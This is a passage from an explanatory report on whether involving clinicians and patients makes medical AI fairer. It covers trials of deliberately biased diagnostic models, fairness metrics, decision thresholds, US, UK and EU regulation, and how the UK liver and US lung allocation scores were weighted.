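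In a trial published in 2025, Rossetti and colleagues randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two health systems to use CONCERN or continue with usual care. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays. The risk of death at any given time was 36% lower in the units using CONCERN, and stays were shorter. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25%, perhaps because staff recognised deterioration sooner.

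This trial is much better evidence of benefit than the TREWS study, and the choice of the tool's inputs plainly depended on nursing knowledge. But like the trial in Thailand, it compared the tool only with usual care. A model using only vital signs might have saved some of the same patients.

The main results are for all patients together. A breakdown by group would be particularly useful because CONCERN relies on how closely nurses watch each patient, which makes the tool useful but could also bias its scores. If nurses check less often on patients who don't speak English, for example, CONCERN could underestimate those patients' risk because their records have fewer entries.

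### Whether clinicians catch a biased model

A hospital might accept some bias in a model because a clinician makes the final decision and could correct it. The primary care doctors who used the cost algorithm barely changed the racial make-up of the patients enrolled, but that evidence did not come from an experiment. Jabbour and colleagues directly tested whether clinicians correct a model's bias in a JAMA study published in December 2023.

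Researchers recruited doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients, and 457 completed at least one case. Each case described a patient with acute respiratory failure and included symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was the cause. They assessed two cases without AI, then six with an AI model's predictions. For three of those six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model.

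One biased model predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, another predicted heart failure for anyone with a body mass index of 30 or more, and a third predicted COPD whenever the X-ray was blurred. The researchers randomly assigned about half the clinicians to also see explanations, which were X-rays highlighting the areas that had influenced the model. For the biased models, these areas were irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have warned clinicians not to trust the predictions.

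| AI help | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with explanations | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% |

The biased models made clinicians about 11 percentage points less accurate than they were without help. Adding explanations recovered about two points of that loss, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A moderate benefit is still possible, but the clinicians did not recover most of the lost accuracy.

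AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. Clinicians who know this might do better, and so might those who have used the same model for months, since three biased cases give little chance to notice a pattern. But an editorial published with the study warned that time pressure in real hospitals would probably make such errors worse.

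The experiment did not test racial bias, and one of the three model faults it tested concerned image quality rather than a group of patients. It is strong evidence that clinicians can follow a model with a consistent fault, but weaker evidence of how often they would follow one that, for example, underestimated illness in Black patients.

### When help from a fair model widens a gap

A model can also increase inequality without being biased itself. Groh and colleagues (2024) asked 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors from 39 countries to diagnose skin diseases from a set of 364 photographs covering 46 diseases. The doctors could suggest up to four diagnoses per photograph. Without AI help, the dermatologists included the right diagnosis 38% of the time and the primary care doctors 19%. Both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin.

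The researchers then showed the doctors suggestions from a model they had designed to perform about equally well across skin tones. Accuracy rose by more than a third, in relative terms, among both specialists and primary care doctors. The accuracy gap between light and dark skin did not widen significantly among specialists, but it grew by about five percentage points among primary care doctors.

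The average accuracy of a doctor with AI help depends on which suggestions the doctor accepts. Suppose a doctor's accuracy alone is *a*, the model is right in a share *m* of the cases the doctor gets wrong, and the doctor accepts a share *q* of those correct suggestions. If the doctor never gives up a correct answer, accuracy with help is

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *m* × *q*

Suppose a primary care doctor working alone diagnoses 21% of cases correctly on light skin and 17% on dark skin, and a model is right in 60% of the missed cases for both. If the doctor accepts half of the model's correct suggestions on light skin and 40% on dark skin, accuracy would rise to about 45% and 37%. The gap would double from four points to eight, even though the model is equally accurate on the missed cases in both groups.

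These acceptance rates are invented, and the experiment doesn't establish that this was the cause. A doctor who has seen few examples of a disease on dark skin might find a correct suggestion harder to recognise. A dermatologist on the development team could help make the model equally accurate on light and dark skin, as this one was, and the problem could still occur.

The primary care doctors still became more accurate on dark skin, so training them on more images of dark skin would be better than withdrawing the tool.

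### Interfaces and training

Changing how a model presents its output can reduce the harm it does. Adam and colleagues (2022) gave 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians summaries of calls about mental health emergencies and asked them to choose between sending medical help and calling the police. A deliberately biased model recommended the police more often for Black and Muslim men, and participants who saw these recommendations became more likely to choose the police for those men.

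The researchers showed other participants the same model's output as a flag for risk of violence, without advice on what to do. These participants' decisions did not differ by race or religion. The way the output was presented therefore made a difference, even though the model was equally biased in both cases. Embedded clinicians could influence that presentation late in a project, when the label and training data are already fixed.

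Training doctors seems to offer less protection. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues reported a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a course on using AI. Half received language model advice that contained deliberate errors in some cases. Their average diagnostic score was 73%, compared with 85% for those whose advice had no deliberate errors. The trial had no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether they would have done worse. The errors were also unrelated to patients' demographics.

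Goh and colleagues (2025) found a more encouraging result. They showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor with chest pain. Some saw a White man and others a Black woman with the same symptoms. The physicians answered questions about the case, then consulted GPT-4 and could change their answers. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the White man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman, so consulting GPT-4 improved accuracy by a similar amount for both patients.

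The physicians may have improved partly because they had a second chance to answer. The researchers also had not made the model biased, so the result shows that AI help need not worsen a gap. It does not show that physicians would have resisted a biased model. Neither these researchers nor Qazi and colleagues compared tools built with clinicians to tools built without them.

### More use spreads whatever the model does

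Development teams that include clinicians seem to make tools that fit better into hospital work. Duke's limit on alarms per nurse is one example. Suresh Balu, who directs Duke's health innovation institute, said in Duke Health's *Duke’s Augmented Intelligence System Helps Prevent Sepsis in the ED* that the sepsis system's launch would not have succeeded without frontline clinicians.

Studies from other hospitals are consistent with this. *Real-World Barriers to and Facilitators of Implementing AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) lists poor fit with clinical work among the common obstacles, and early attention to users' needs among the factors that helped. These findings come from only nine studies, all found in a search that ended in May 2022.

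Alerts can't help patients if staff ignore them, and response rates can vary widely. Clinicians recorded an assessment for 89% of TREWS alerts, while Mirugwe cites a health system where staff acknowledged 13% of Epic's alerts in 2023. The two figures measure slightly different actions, and the TREWS rate may be higher partly because TREWS has fewer false alarms.

Greater use can also widen the gap in care between groups when a tool works better for one of them. Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 patients with sepsis, and doctors would promptly treat 60 in each group without the tool. Of the 40 they would miss in each group, the tool flags 32 in group A and 16 in group B.

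| Share of alerts that staff act on | Promptly treated in group A | Promptly treated in group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 25% | 68 | 64 | 4 |
| 75% | 84 | 72 | 12 |

Both groups benefit as use increases, but group A benefits twice as much. Making the tool easier to use therefore saves more patients but also widens the gap between the groups.

The result is worse if staff take the absence of an alert as reassurance. If doctors then delayed treatment for 16 group B patients whom they would otherwise have treated promptly, only 56 would get prompt treatment at the highest level of use, leaving group B worse off than with no tool. Staff who ignore a tool limit this harm as well as the benefit.

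Staff don't respond equally to every correct alert. At Johns Hopkins, they were more likely to dismiss one if the patient was younger or lacked the usual symptoms. A group whose sepsis tends to look different could benefit less from the model even if it flagged their cases as reliably as anyone else's. To check for this, a hospital could count how many septic patients in each group the model flagged and how many of those alerts staff acted on, and measure how long treatment took. It would also need to review a sample of patients the model didn't flag, including some who never had a blood culture.

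## Whether involvement adds trust without changing the model

A hospital can ask clinicians to help build a tool, win their support and still end up with the model it would have had without them. Staff would then use the tool more, but its errors would affect the same patients as before. Sceptics think participation in AI often works this way. Defenders of participation reply that trust, accountability and a fair hearing are worth having even when accuracy stays the same.

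### How participation can endorse a decision already made

In *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022) warn of "participation washing", in which an organisation invites people in, gains their apparent consent and carries on as planned. The practice is older than AI. International development agencies used participation to overcome local resistance to their schemes. Some cities require public workshops before they issue permits, and these can become a performance in which the experts ignore what residents say.

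Sloane's essay, reposted as Daily Quiddity's *The Next Dangerous Fad in Machine Learning* (2020), describes nurses and doctors helping to develop a sepsis tool as its example of a participatory project. It calls such methods "much-needed" but "no silver bullet".

The 2022 paper describes participation as work, as consultation and as justice, and argues that each fails under different conditions. Participation as work includes labelling images and fitting a new tool into a daily routine. It becomes exploitative when people do this without consent, pay or any power over the terms. A physician may be paid well to rate a chatbot's answers but have no say in how the company uses the ratings.

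Consultation is short-term, and it tends to fail when developers ask the wrong people or make no lasting commitment to the ones they ask. It also becomes less effective as a product spreads, because a company may consult staff at one hospital and then sell the tool to hundreds of others, where repeating the exercise would cost too much. Watson for Oncology had this problem when hospitals abroad used it, because it reflected the preferences of one New York hospital.

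Participation as justice means a long partnership that addresses the causes of harm. Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies can manage this, because they need products they can scale cheaply and they guard their technical secrets.

Donia and Shaw (2021) apply similar reasoning to healthcare in *Co-design and Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Health*. They focus mainly on patients and the public, though their definition of co-design covers any end user. In their view, co-design gives health AI legitimacy it may not deserve. They expect co-design to fail when powerful organisations have already set the goals, when the team considers only problems that technology can solve, or when someone adapts the tool after launch for a purpose the participants never discussed.

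Designers have limited freedom. In one project, physiotherapists helped decide how a rehabilitation algorithm would assess patients' movements, but the system's technical capabilities also shaped those decisions. Giving the physiotherapists more say in meetings would not have removed the technical limits.

Neither paper measures how often participation leaves a product unchanged, and in medicine participation sometimes changes the product a great deal. Dermatologists on the Stanford team helped build the biopsy-labelled dataset that made skin cancer models more accurate on dark skin. The critique is therefore more useful as a list of warning signs than as a verdict on participation in general. Many medical projects show at least one of these signs, because clinicians often join late and seldom discuss bias.

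### What involvement is worth if accuracy stays the same

The practical defence of involvement is that clinicians may be more willing to act on a tool that respected colleagues helped to design. This is a good argument when the tool works well for every group of patients, but if it works badly for one group, greater trust can lead clinicians to act on more of its errors and harm more patients in that group.

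Another defence of involvement is that it makes someone answerable. If a named doctor approved the decision threshold, colleagues know whom to ask about it, and the doctor has a professional reputation to protect. *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias* calls for engagement with patients and communities throughout an algorithm's life, and separately for accountability for fair outcomes. Both are necessary, because a doctor who approves a model without seeing its error rates by group has accepted responsibility for something they can't judge, and one who sees the error rates but can't delay the launch is in an equally poor position.

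The third defence is that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. This is a core assumption of the co-design tradition, which Donia and Shaw trace to Scandinavia in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when union members and academics studied workplace computers together to strengthen workers' bargaining position. Nurses who will have to answer a new alarm have a claim to be heard about it, whether or not their comments improve the model.

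This is a sound reason to involve clinicians, but it doesn't show that the model is fairer. By the same reasoning, patients have at least as strong a claim to be heard, and clinicians can't exercise it for them. A hearing is also worth little if the decision is already final, so this defence fails under much the same conditions that the sceptics describe.

### Whether trust follows quality

There is little direct evidence that clinicians trust a medical tool more when they help build it, but an experiment from outside medicine suggests they might. In 2018, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people were more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The amount of adjustment allowed made little difference. If clinicians react the same way, a token role in design could earn nearly as much goodwill as a substantial one.

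Trust may also depend only weakly on how good an algorithm is. *Influence of the algorithm's reliability and transparency in the user's decision-making process* (2023) reports a test in which about 60 people considered a medical recommendation algorithm. On a five-point scale, their average attitude to using it was 4.06 when it was reliable and 3.83 when it was not, a difference that chance could explain. They rated it as moderately fair (3.62) regardless of its reliability or transparency. With so few participants, the true effect of reliability on attitude could range from slightly negative to about 0.6 points, so the study can't show that people ignore quality.

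Stronger evidence comes from the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. Clinicians often followed deliberately biased models that they had not helped build, even though they had the medical knowledge to reject the predictions.

Health Education England, formerly the training body for England's health service, reviewed earlier research and interviewed people about confidence in medical AI. It reported that clinicians are more likely to trust AI on subjects outside their expertise, while specialists question it more. This is a problem if a few embedded specialists are expected to vouch for a tool, because the colleagues most likely to rely on it may be the least able to notice its mistakes.

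Explanations can also lead people to trust a model more than they should. Health Education England gives the example of a collapsed-lung detector whose heat maps highlight the same areas for most patients, whether or not they have the condition. Evans and colleagues cite evidence that practitioners may trust a wrong prediction if its explanation seems satisfactory. Clinicians who ask developers for better explanations, as they often do at the prototype stage, may therefore get a tool that is more persuasive but no more accurate.

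To test whether involvement makes staff better at judging a tool or only more trusting of it, researchers could randomly assign staff to help design the tool or not, then show each group either a sound version or a faulty one. These are invented results on a five-point scale of trust.

| | Sound version | Faulty version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who helped with the design | 4.5 | 4.3 | 0.2 |
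| Staff who did not | 3.8 | 3.6 | 0.2 |

Here, involvement raises trust by 0.7 points for both versions and does not help staff tell them apart. If involvement improved their judgment, the difference in the top row would be larger than the difference in the row below.

### What guidance asks of developers

Guidance on medical AI is often vague about what clinicians should do. Of the 32 frameworks that Evans and colleagues reviewed, nine make no recommendations about practitioners. Most of the rest treat them as users of the finished tool, and only a minority treat them as experts who could improve it. Four frameworks recommend clinical input when a team first defines the problem, and two suggest that clinicians help choose a model's inputs. None recommends involving them in monitoring a tool after launch, although they might be the first to see it fail.

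One framework's discussion describes clinician involvement as a check on "underlying biases", but its list of recommendations leaves this out.

Reporting guidelines, the checklists that researchers follow when they publish a study, are a particular weakness. Evans and colleagues found that none of them requires expert clinical input. Four of the formal guidelines expect authors to report something about the clinicians who will use the tool, but researchers can still complete a checklist without saying what clinicians contributed to the model. This makes it hard for readers to tell whether clinicians influenced the model or were included as a courtesy.

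In the UK, the Department of Health and Social Care's guide to good practice encourages clinicians and technical experts to work together on design, testing and approval. It warns against "retrofitting" clinical input too late. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments and technologies, has a looser standard. According to Evans and colleagues, a company can meet NICE's recommendation by showing that relevant professionals took part in design, development or testing, or simply that they support the tool's use. Under the last option, professionals must approve of the tool but need not have influenced it, which is what the sceptics object to. NICE's framework does have a separate standard on health inequalities and bias.

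The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its UK and Canadian counterparts also recommend using clinical expertise throughout development. Their non-binding principles, published in 2021, address results as well, recommending that test plans consider important subgroups of patients.

### Which rules require a result

US federal rules have recently moved away from disclosure. An earlier rule, HTI-1, covered predictive tools supplied with certified health record software, which supports care in more than 96% of US hospitals. Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency* explains that the rule was meant to let clinicians assess algorithms for fairness, validity and safety. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that, from January 2025, software companies had to make 31 facts about each tool available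 to users, including its intended patients, training data, known risks and performance. They also had to manage the tool's risks.

On 26 October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) finalised a rule called HTI-5 that removes these requirements. The agency had argued that the disclosures, often called model cards, had not been shown to be clinically useful, according to the law firm Reed Smith. ONC originally proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria, but the final rule removes 14 and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). It still drops the model card requirements (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). Most of the rule takes effect in late December 2026, and the rest on 1 January 2027.

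The agency's complaint has some merit, because busy clinicians may never open a page of 31 facts. But an embedded clinician or a hospital's purchasing team could have used them to ask why a tool had no results for a group. HTI-1 never required the results to be equal, so removing it takes away information but not a fairness standard.

In the US, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination by race, sex, age, disability and other characteristics in federally funded healthcare. A 2024 regulation applied this ban to tools that support decisions about patients. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that it covers flowcharts as well as software, so it is broad enough to include a race-corrected kidney equation. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to find tools that use characteristics such as race or sex as inputs, then to reduce the risk of discrimination from their use.

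The cost algorithm did not use race, so a hospital that checked only for inputs such as race would have missed it. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to the algorithm.

A court has since struck down parts of the 2024 regulation, the US health department announced in June (HHS, 2026). The struck parts concerned gender identity and the rest remain in force, according to *PRIA's Court Strips Gender Identity Rules From 2024 Health Nondiscrimination Rule*. How strictly the government will enforce them is less certain. In spring 2025, when hospitals' duties were about to begin, the American College of Radiology warned that changing priorities and a departmental reorganisation had made the government's intentions unclear.

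The European Union's AI Act puts more weight on testing than on consultation. For high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, developers must examine their data for possible biases and take steps to reduce them. Where appropriate, they must also tell users how the system performs for specific groups. The Act lists stakeholder participation in design among the aims of voluntary codes of conduct. As of December 2026, the high-risk duties did not yet apply to medical devices.

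| Rule or guidance | Participation | Bias and results | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE framework, UK | Involvement or professional support | Consider inequalities and bias | Guidance |
| FDA, UK and Canadian principles | Expertise throughout | Consider subgroups in testing | Guidance |
| HTI-1, US | None required | Disclose performance and risks | Being removed by HTI-5 |
| Section 1557 regulation, US | None required | Reasonable efforts to prevent discrimination | In force, enforcement uncertain |
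| AI Act, EU | Voluntary | Examine data, report group performance where appropriate | Not yet applicable to medical devices |

None of these guidance documents sets a minimum sensitivity for any group of patients. A developer could follow the guidance on involving clinicians and still release a model that misses most cases in one group. A regulator might object only if someone had measured the model's sensitivity in that group.

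As federal requirements narrow, more of the oversight falls to buyers. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (2026), Runquist urges hospital leaders to demand transparency from vendors and provides a checklist and sample contract clauses. A small rural hospital may lack the bargaining power that a large system could use to insist on subgroup results, which is presumably why Runquist suggests a separate approach for smaller and safety-net systems.

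### What patients and communities add

Clinicians can't speak for everyone a model affects. Parker, Vardoulakis and colleagues at Google (2025) reviewed research on this in *Participatory AI Considerations for Advancing Racial Health Equity*. Nine of the 25 papers in their core set studied people directly on questions of health equity, and only two of those nine brought participants together in groups to consider what health AI should become. Most research in the field engaged people for a single session.

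They want participants to discuss who owns the data, who sets a project's priorities and who profits from it. They also want developers to consider how patients feel about their care, since Black patients often report that staff dismiss or disbelieve their pain. Above all, they want communities to be free to decide that AI is the wrong solution to their problem. In Rambach and colleagues' review, clinicians raised narrower concerns about bias, such as inconsistent outputs and overly generic recommendations. Those clinicians were mostly commenting on a tool that someone had already decided to build.

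This compares two bodies of literature rather than testing patients against clinicians. Many of the topics Parker and colleagues list are also ones they think participants *should* discuss, not necessarily ones participants raised. In workshops on creative AI that Parker and colleagues cite, participants did not consider injustice until the organisers asked about it. Simply adding a patient to a committee may therefore achieve as little as adding a doctor.

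In the study of Google's Med-PaLM 2, consumers reported bias in the model's answers more often than physicians or health equity experts did, although it was unclear which group was right.

*Tufts University's Community Advisory Board* describes a group of community advisers that meets monthly with researchers studying fatal opioid overdoses in Massachusetts. The advisers used their experience of running programmes across the state to help identify which factors the researchers should extract from a large public health database. This let them influence a model's possible inputs at a stage when most medical projects have not yet consulted anyone. Their involvement does not by itself show that predictions became more accurate for any group.

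Choosing advisers is harder in addiction treatment than in most fields. *Are Treatment Services Ready for the Use of Big Data Analytics* warns that developers easily overlook people who use drugs when they invite the public to help with AI. Some of these people also lack the technology or skills to leave a digital record, so they may be missing from the data as well as from advisory meetings. Doctors at addiction clinics know their patients, but not necessarily the people who stay away. Advisory boards can also discuss the ethics of biased algorithms, the subject of *Engaging an advisory board in discussions* by Brandt, Au and colleagues (2025).

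Parker and colleagues note that developers often consult community leaders or other stand-ins instead of the people a system will affect. In medical AI, clinicians often serve as these stand-ins. They may do it well, but a team should still record whose views it heard directly.

### Signs of real influence

A log of design decisions is the simplest evidence that clinicians' involvement mattered. For each suggestion, it should record who made it and when, what the developers had planned, and what they did in response, including their reasons for any rejection. If a log showed 40 comments and only two changes, both to the colour of a warning, a hospital could infer that clinicians had little influence on the design.

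Power to stop a release is stronger evidence, provided the team agrees on it in advance. The agreement should name who can halt the launch and on what grounds, such as missing results for a group that makes up a tenth of the hospital's patients. If the developer's management can overrule a halt the next day, this power is only advisory. The people who hold it also need access to the test results and some protection from managers who want the tool launched. Whether patients' representatives should also hold this power is open to debate, but the NAACP has called for a community veto.

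Neither of these shows that the model became fairer. To show that, the team needs subgroup results from before and after the change, on the same patients. The invented model, for example, found 8 of 20 ill patients in group B. Suppose a clinician objects to one input, and the revised model finds 13 of the 20. It finds six patients the old version missed, but misses one the old version found.

If the change made no real difference, each of those seven patients would be equally likely to favour either version. The chance of a split at least as uneven as six to one, in either direction, is

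2 × (1 + 7) / 2⁷ = 12.5%

so the improvement could easily be luck. With 200 ill patients and the same proportions, the split would be 60 to 10, and the chance of that is less than one in a million. A hospital with few patients from group B could pool its results with other hospitals to reach such numbers.

The team should also report false alarms and the results for group A. A model can find more cases in every group by flagging more people, so if the developers lowered the threshold in the same month, the improvement may have had nothing to do with the clinician's objection. Running the old model at a threshold that flags as many patients as the new model does would show whether the lower threshold explains the improvement.

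## Which value judgments clinicians can settle

Suppose a revised model finds five more ill patients in group B but also flags 30 more healthy ones. Whether that is an improvement depends partly on facts, such as how many of the five will recover because doctors treated them earlier and how many of the 30 will have side effects. Clinicians are usually the best source of these facts. It also depends on a value judgment about how bad a missed illness is compared with an unnecessary treatment, and two doctors who agree on every medical fact can still disagree about that.

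Value specification means deciding and writing down what a system should aim for and how it should trade one harm against another. Embedded clinicians do this when they choose a decision threshold or assign points in a rubric such as HealthBench's, though they may think of it as a technical task.

### The values inside a threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a patient is ill. Compared with doing nothing, treatment brings a benefit *B* if the patient is ill and a harm *H* if the patient is healthy. The expected gain from treatment is

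*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*

Treatment is worthwhile when this is above zero, which means that *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*. Adding *pH* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *H*) > *H*, so doctors should treat when

*p* > *H*/(*H* + *B*)

If the benefit is four times the harm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. It falls to 10% if the benefit is nine times the harm, and to 5% if it is 19 times the harm.

With the revised model, five patients gain *B* and 30 suffer *H*, so it is better only if *B* is more than six times *H*. A clinician would therefore release it if they put the ratio at nine, but not if they put it at four.

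The clinicians who proposed such different thresholds for the ovarian tumour model ADNEX were, in effect, disagreeing about this ratio. Some of their disagreement may be factual, because the larger operation could be riskier in some hospitals than in others. If a team agrees on complication rates before anyone proposes a threshold, any remaining disagreement is about values. The patient has a better claim than her surgeon to settle it, because the benefit and the harm both fall on her.

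Poor calibration can change the values a model applies without anyone choosing to. Suppose a model is accurate for group A but predicts only 60% of the true risk in group B, as in the earlier example where the records showed 6% instead of 10%. A patient in group B then needs a higher true risk than a patient in group A to reach the same score.

| Benefit compared with harm | Chosen threshold | True risk needed in group B | Ratio this implies for group B |
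|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 20% | 33% | 2 times |
| 9 times | 10% | 17% | 5 times |
| 19 times | 5% | 8% | 11 times |

With a 10% threshold, the hospital intends to count a missed illness as nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. In group B, it acts as if a missed illness were only five times as bad. Clinicians and statisticians can correct this without a moral debate, because the error is factual.

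Of the 63 fairness metrics that Matos and colleagues reviewed, only one measures clinical utility. It calculates a net benefit for each group:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × *w*

Prevalence is the share of the group that has the disease, specificity is the share of healthy patients the model does not flag, and *w* is *H*/*B*. The other 62 metrics either leave out how much each kind of error matters or include an unstated weighting.

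### When fairness criteria conflict

Developers also make a value judgment when they choose a definition of fairness, because a model often can't satisfy several at once. In this invented example, the disease is twice as common in group A as in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With the disease | 200 | 100 |
| With the disease and flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Without the disease but flagged | 160 | 80 |
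| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 50% | 50% |
| Share of healthy patients flagged | 20% | 8.9% |

The model finds the same share of ill patients in both groups, and flagged patients are equally likely to be ill in both. But a healthy person in group A is more than twice as likely to get a false alarm as one in group B. If the developers cut group A's false alarms to 8.9% without missing more cases, 69% of its flagged patients would be ill, compared with 50% in group B. As long as disease rates differ and the model raises some false alarms, it can't equalise all three measures.

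Some metrics instead require the model to flag the same share of each group. Even a perfect model would fail this test, because it would flag 20% of group A and 10% of group B. To flag 15% of each group, it would have to miss 50 ill patients in group A and flag 50 healthy ones in group B.

That sounds absurd if the disease rates are right, but it may be reasonable if they aren't. Matos and colleagues consider metrics that ignore the labels more appropriate when the labels reflect unequal access to care. Clinicians can help establish whether group B really has less disease or doctors test it less often. Even then, someone must decide which patients should bear the remaining errors.

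Some metrics build in a particular theory of justice. One is a model's sensitivity in the group it serves worst, in line with the philosopher John Rawls's concern for the worst-off. Under another, a model should perform better for groups that have historically carried more disease. Matos and colleagues urge caution with the first and call the second questionable. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* describes metric selection as a policy choice because the trade-offs in critical-care triage differ from those in screening.

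### The UK liver score

Organ allocation makes these choices unusually visible, because a liver that goes to one patient can't go to another. Doctors can give it to the patient who is likely to die soonest or to the one who will gain the most from it. The German survey *Benefit in liver transplantation* points out that the most urgent patients often do worse after surgery.

Since 2018, the UK has used a Transplant Benefit Score to allocate many of its donated livers. The score estimates how much longer a patient would live with a particular donor's liver than without a transplant. The score uses 21 facts about the recipient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*.

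Someone had to choose an objective before statisticians could build the score. According to the UK organ donation service's policy, *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (NHSBT, 2025), a working group that started in 2013 had to recommend the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival after registration. It chose transplant benefit a year later. The service also discussed the principles with patient groups at annual meetings.

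The scheme has done well by its own objective. Allen, Taylor and colleagues found in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that after the scheme began, deaths on the waiting list fell and patients survived longer after joining the list. People involved in the scheme carried out the study, and it compared outcomes before and after the change, so other improvements in care may have contributed.

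Younger patients did less well under the score. Researchers modelled it using patient records from Edinburgh's transplant unit, supplemented by synthetic data. They compared two age groups with equally severe liver disease, and the score predicted almost twice as much benefit for the older group.

| Median prediction | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
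| Survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups' predicted survival with a transplant is so similar because the score counts only the first five years, or about 1,826 days. Suppose a 30-year-old would live for 35 years with a new liver and two without, while a 65-year-old would live for 12 years with one and nine months without. If only the first five years count, the younger patient gains three years and the older one gains four and a quarter. Over a lifetime, the younger patient gains 33 years and the older one gains just over 11.

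The five-year limit has a factual basis, because long-term predictions are less certain. But it also gives no value to any year of life after the fifth, and liver specialists have no special authority to make that value judgment. They can check the predictions, which limited follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data may have distorted.

There is also a good argument for the score. Older patients were likely to die sooner without a transplant, and after the scheme began, death rates on the waiting list became similar across age groups. Someone who wants every patient to have the same chance of surviving the wait could call that fair, while someone who wants every patient to have a chance of reaching old age could call it unfair. So whether the age gap is a harmful bias depends on what the scheme should achieve.

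A group of liver doctors formally monitored the scheme, with feedback from patients and professionals, according to British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025), which invited patients to contribute to a review. Patient charities complained in PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) that the weight given to each factor was unclear, and they asked for a transparent, peer-reviewed algorithm.

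PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that often appears in early adulthood. In September 2025, the charity published *NLOS*, its response to the review committee's draft report. According to the charity, the draft recommended that age no longer count as an unadjusted factor, that the measure of need include quality of life, and that patients be able to appeal. Even an accurate survival score doesn't measure years of exhaustion or itching. The charity also noted that some changes agreed earlier had gone unimplemented for more than five years. Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that by December 2025 the committee had finished and the work was moving to implementation.

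### How the US collected weights for lungs

The US took a more open approach to lungs. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets national allocation rules, wanted one score that combined every consideration. Each candidate gets a rating from 0 to 100 on each factor, and the score is

score = *W*₁*R*₁ + *W*₂*R*₂ + … + *W*ₙ*R*ₙ

where *R* is the rating and *W* is the weight. Doctors and statisticians can work out most of the ratings, such as how long someone is likely to survive without a transplant. The weights express priorities.

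In 2020, the network collected opinions on the weights by showing people pairs of factors. Participants in such exercises decide which of the two factors matters more if everything else is equal, according to HRSA, the federal health agency that oversees the network. The network held a similar exercise for kidneys in 2022 (OPTN, 2022).

OPTN's *Lung Transplantation Committee Meeting Summary* (2020) reports that 44% of the 196 participants in the lung exercise worked in transplant hospitals, 31% were patients, 9% worked for organizations that recover organs, and 5% were members of the public or "other". The patient category included relatives and donors. Two-thirds of it were transplant recipients and their families, and only 17%, or about ten people, were waiting for a transplant or related to someone who was. Many lived near Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged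 them to join.

The groups differed most clearly from the network's Lung Committee, made up largely of specialists, on how to balance urgency against survival after a transplant.

| | Urgency | Survival after transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Lung score in use in 2020 | 67% | 33% |
| Lung Committee | About 75% | About 25% |
| Groups in the exercise | At most 56% | At least 44% |
| Weights proposed in 2021 | 50% | 50% |

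Hospital professionals were the largest group in the exercise, so this wasn't simply a dispute between doctors and patients. Some of the disagreement may also have come from a misunderstanding. The question concerned one-year survival after a transplant, but one person at the committee's meeting suggested that participants might have been thinking of longer survival. The committee later extended the measure to five years, partly in response to participants' comments.

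Staff at organ recovery organisations gave more weight to efficient placement and to people who had previously donated an organ than other groups did, most of which ranked these factors last. The staff's answers may reflect practical knowledge as well as different values, since they deal with the delays that long-distance matching can cause.

The exercise also showed that existing policy did not match the priorities of the committee or the wider community. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) describes an analysis which found that closeness to the donor accounted for 81% of the ranking for adult donors' lungs. Both groups wanted efficiency to count for only about 10%.

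The final proposal gave 25% of the weight to urgency, 25% to survival after a transplant, 25% to children and previous donors, 15% to biological traits that make a match harder to find, and 10% to efficiency. Patients under 18 get 20 points toward their total score. An otherwise identical adult would have to score 80 points higher on the 100-point urgency scale to get the same total, because each urgency point adds a quarter of a point to the total. Because the weights are explicit, anyone can question whether they give children too much priority.

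Miller and Alcorn also report simulations in which the proposed weights reduced deaths on the waiting list from 435 to 260. Giving urgency twice the weight of survival after a transplant, which was closer to what the committee had first wanted, reduced them to 231. The share of recipients who died within two years of a transplant was almost the same, at 23.4% and 23.7%. The community's preference therefore led to 29 more deaths on the waiting list in the simulations, although two-year results can't show all the benefit of choosing patients who will live longer.

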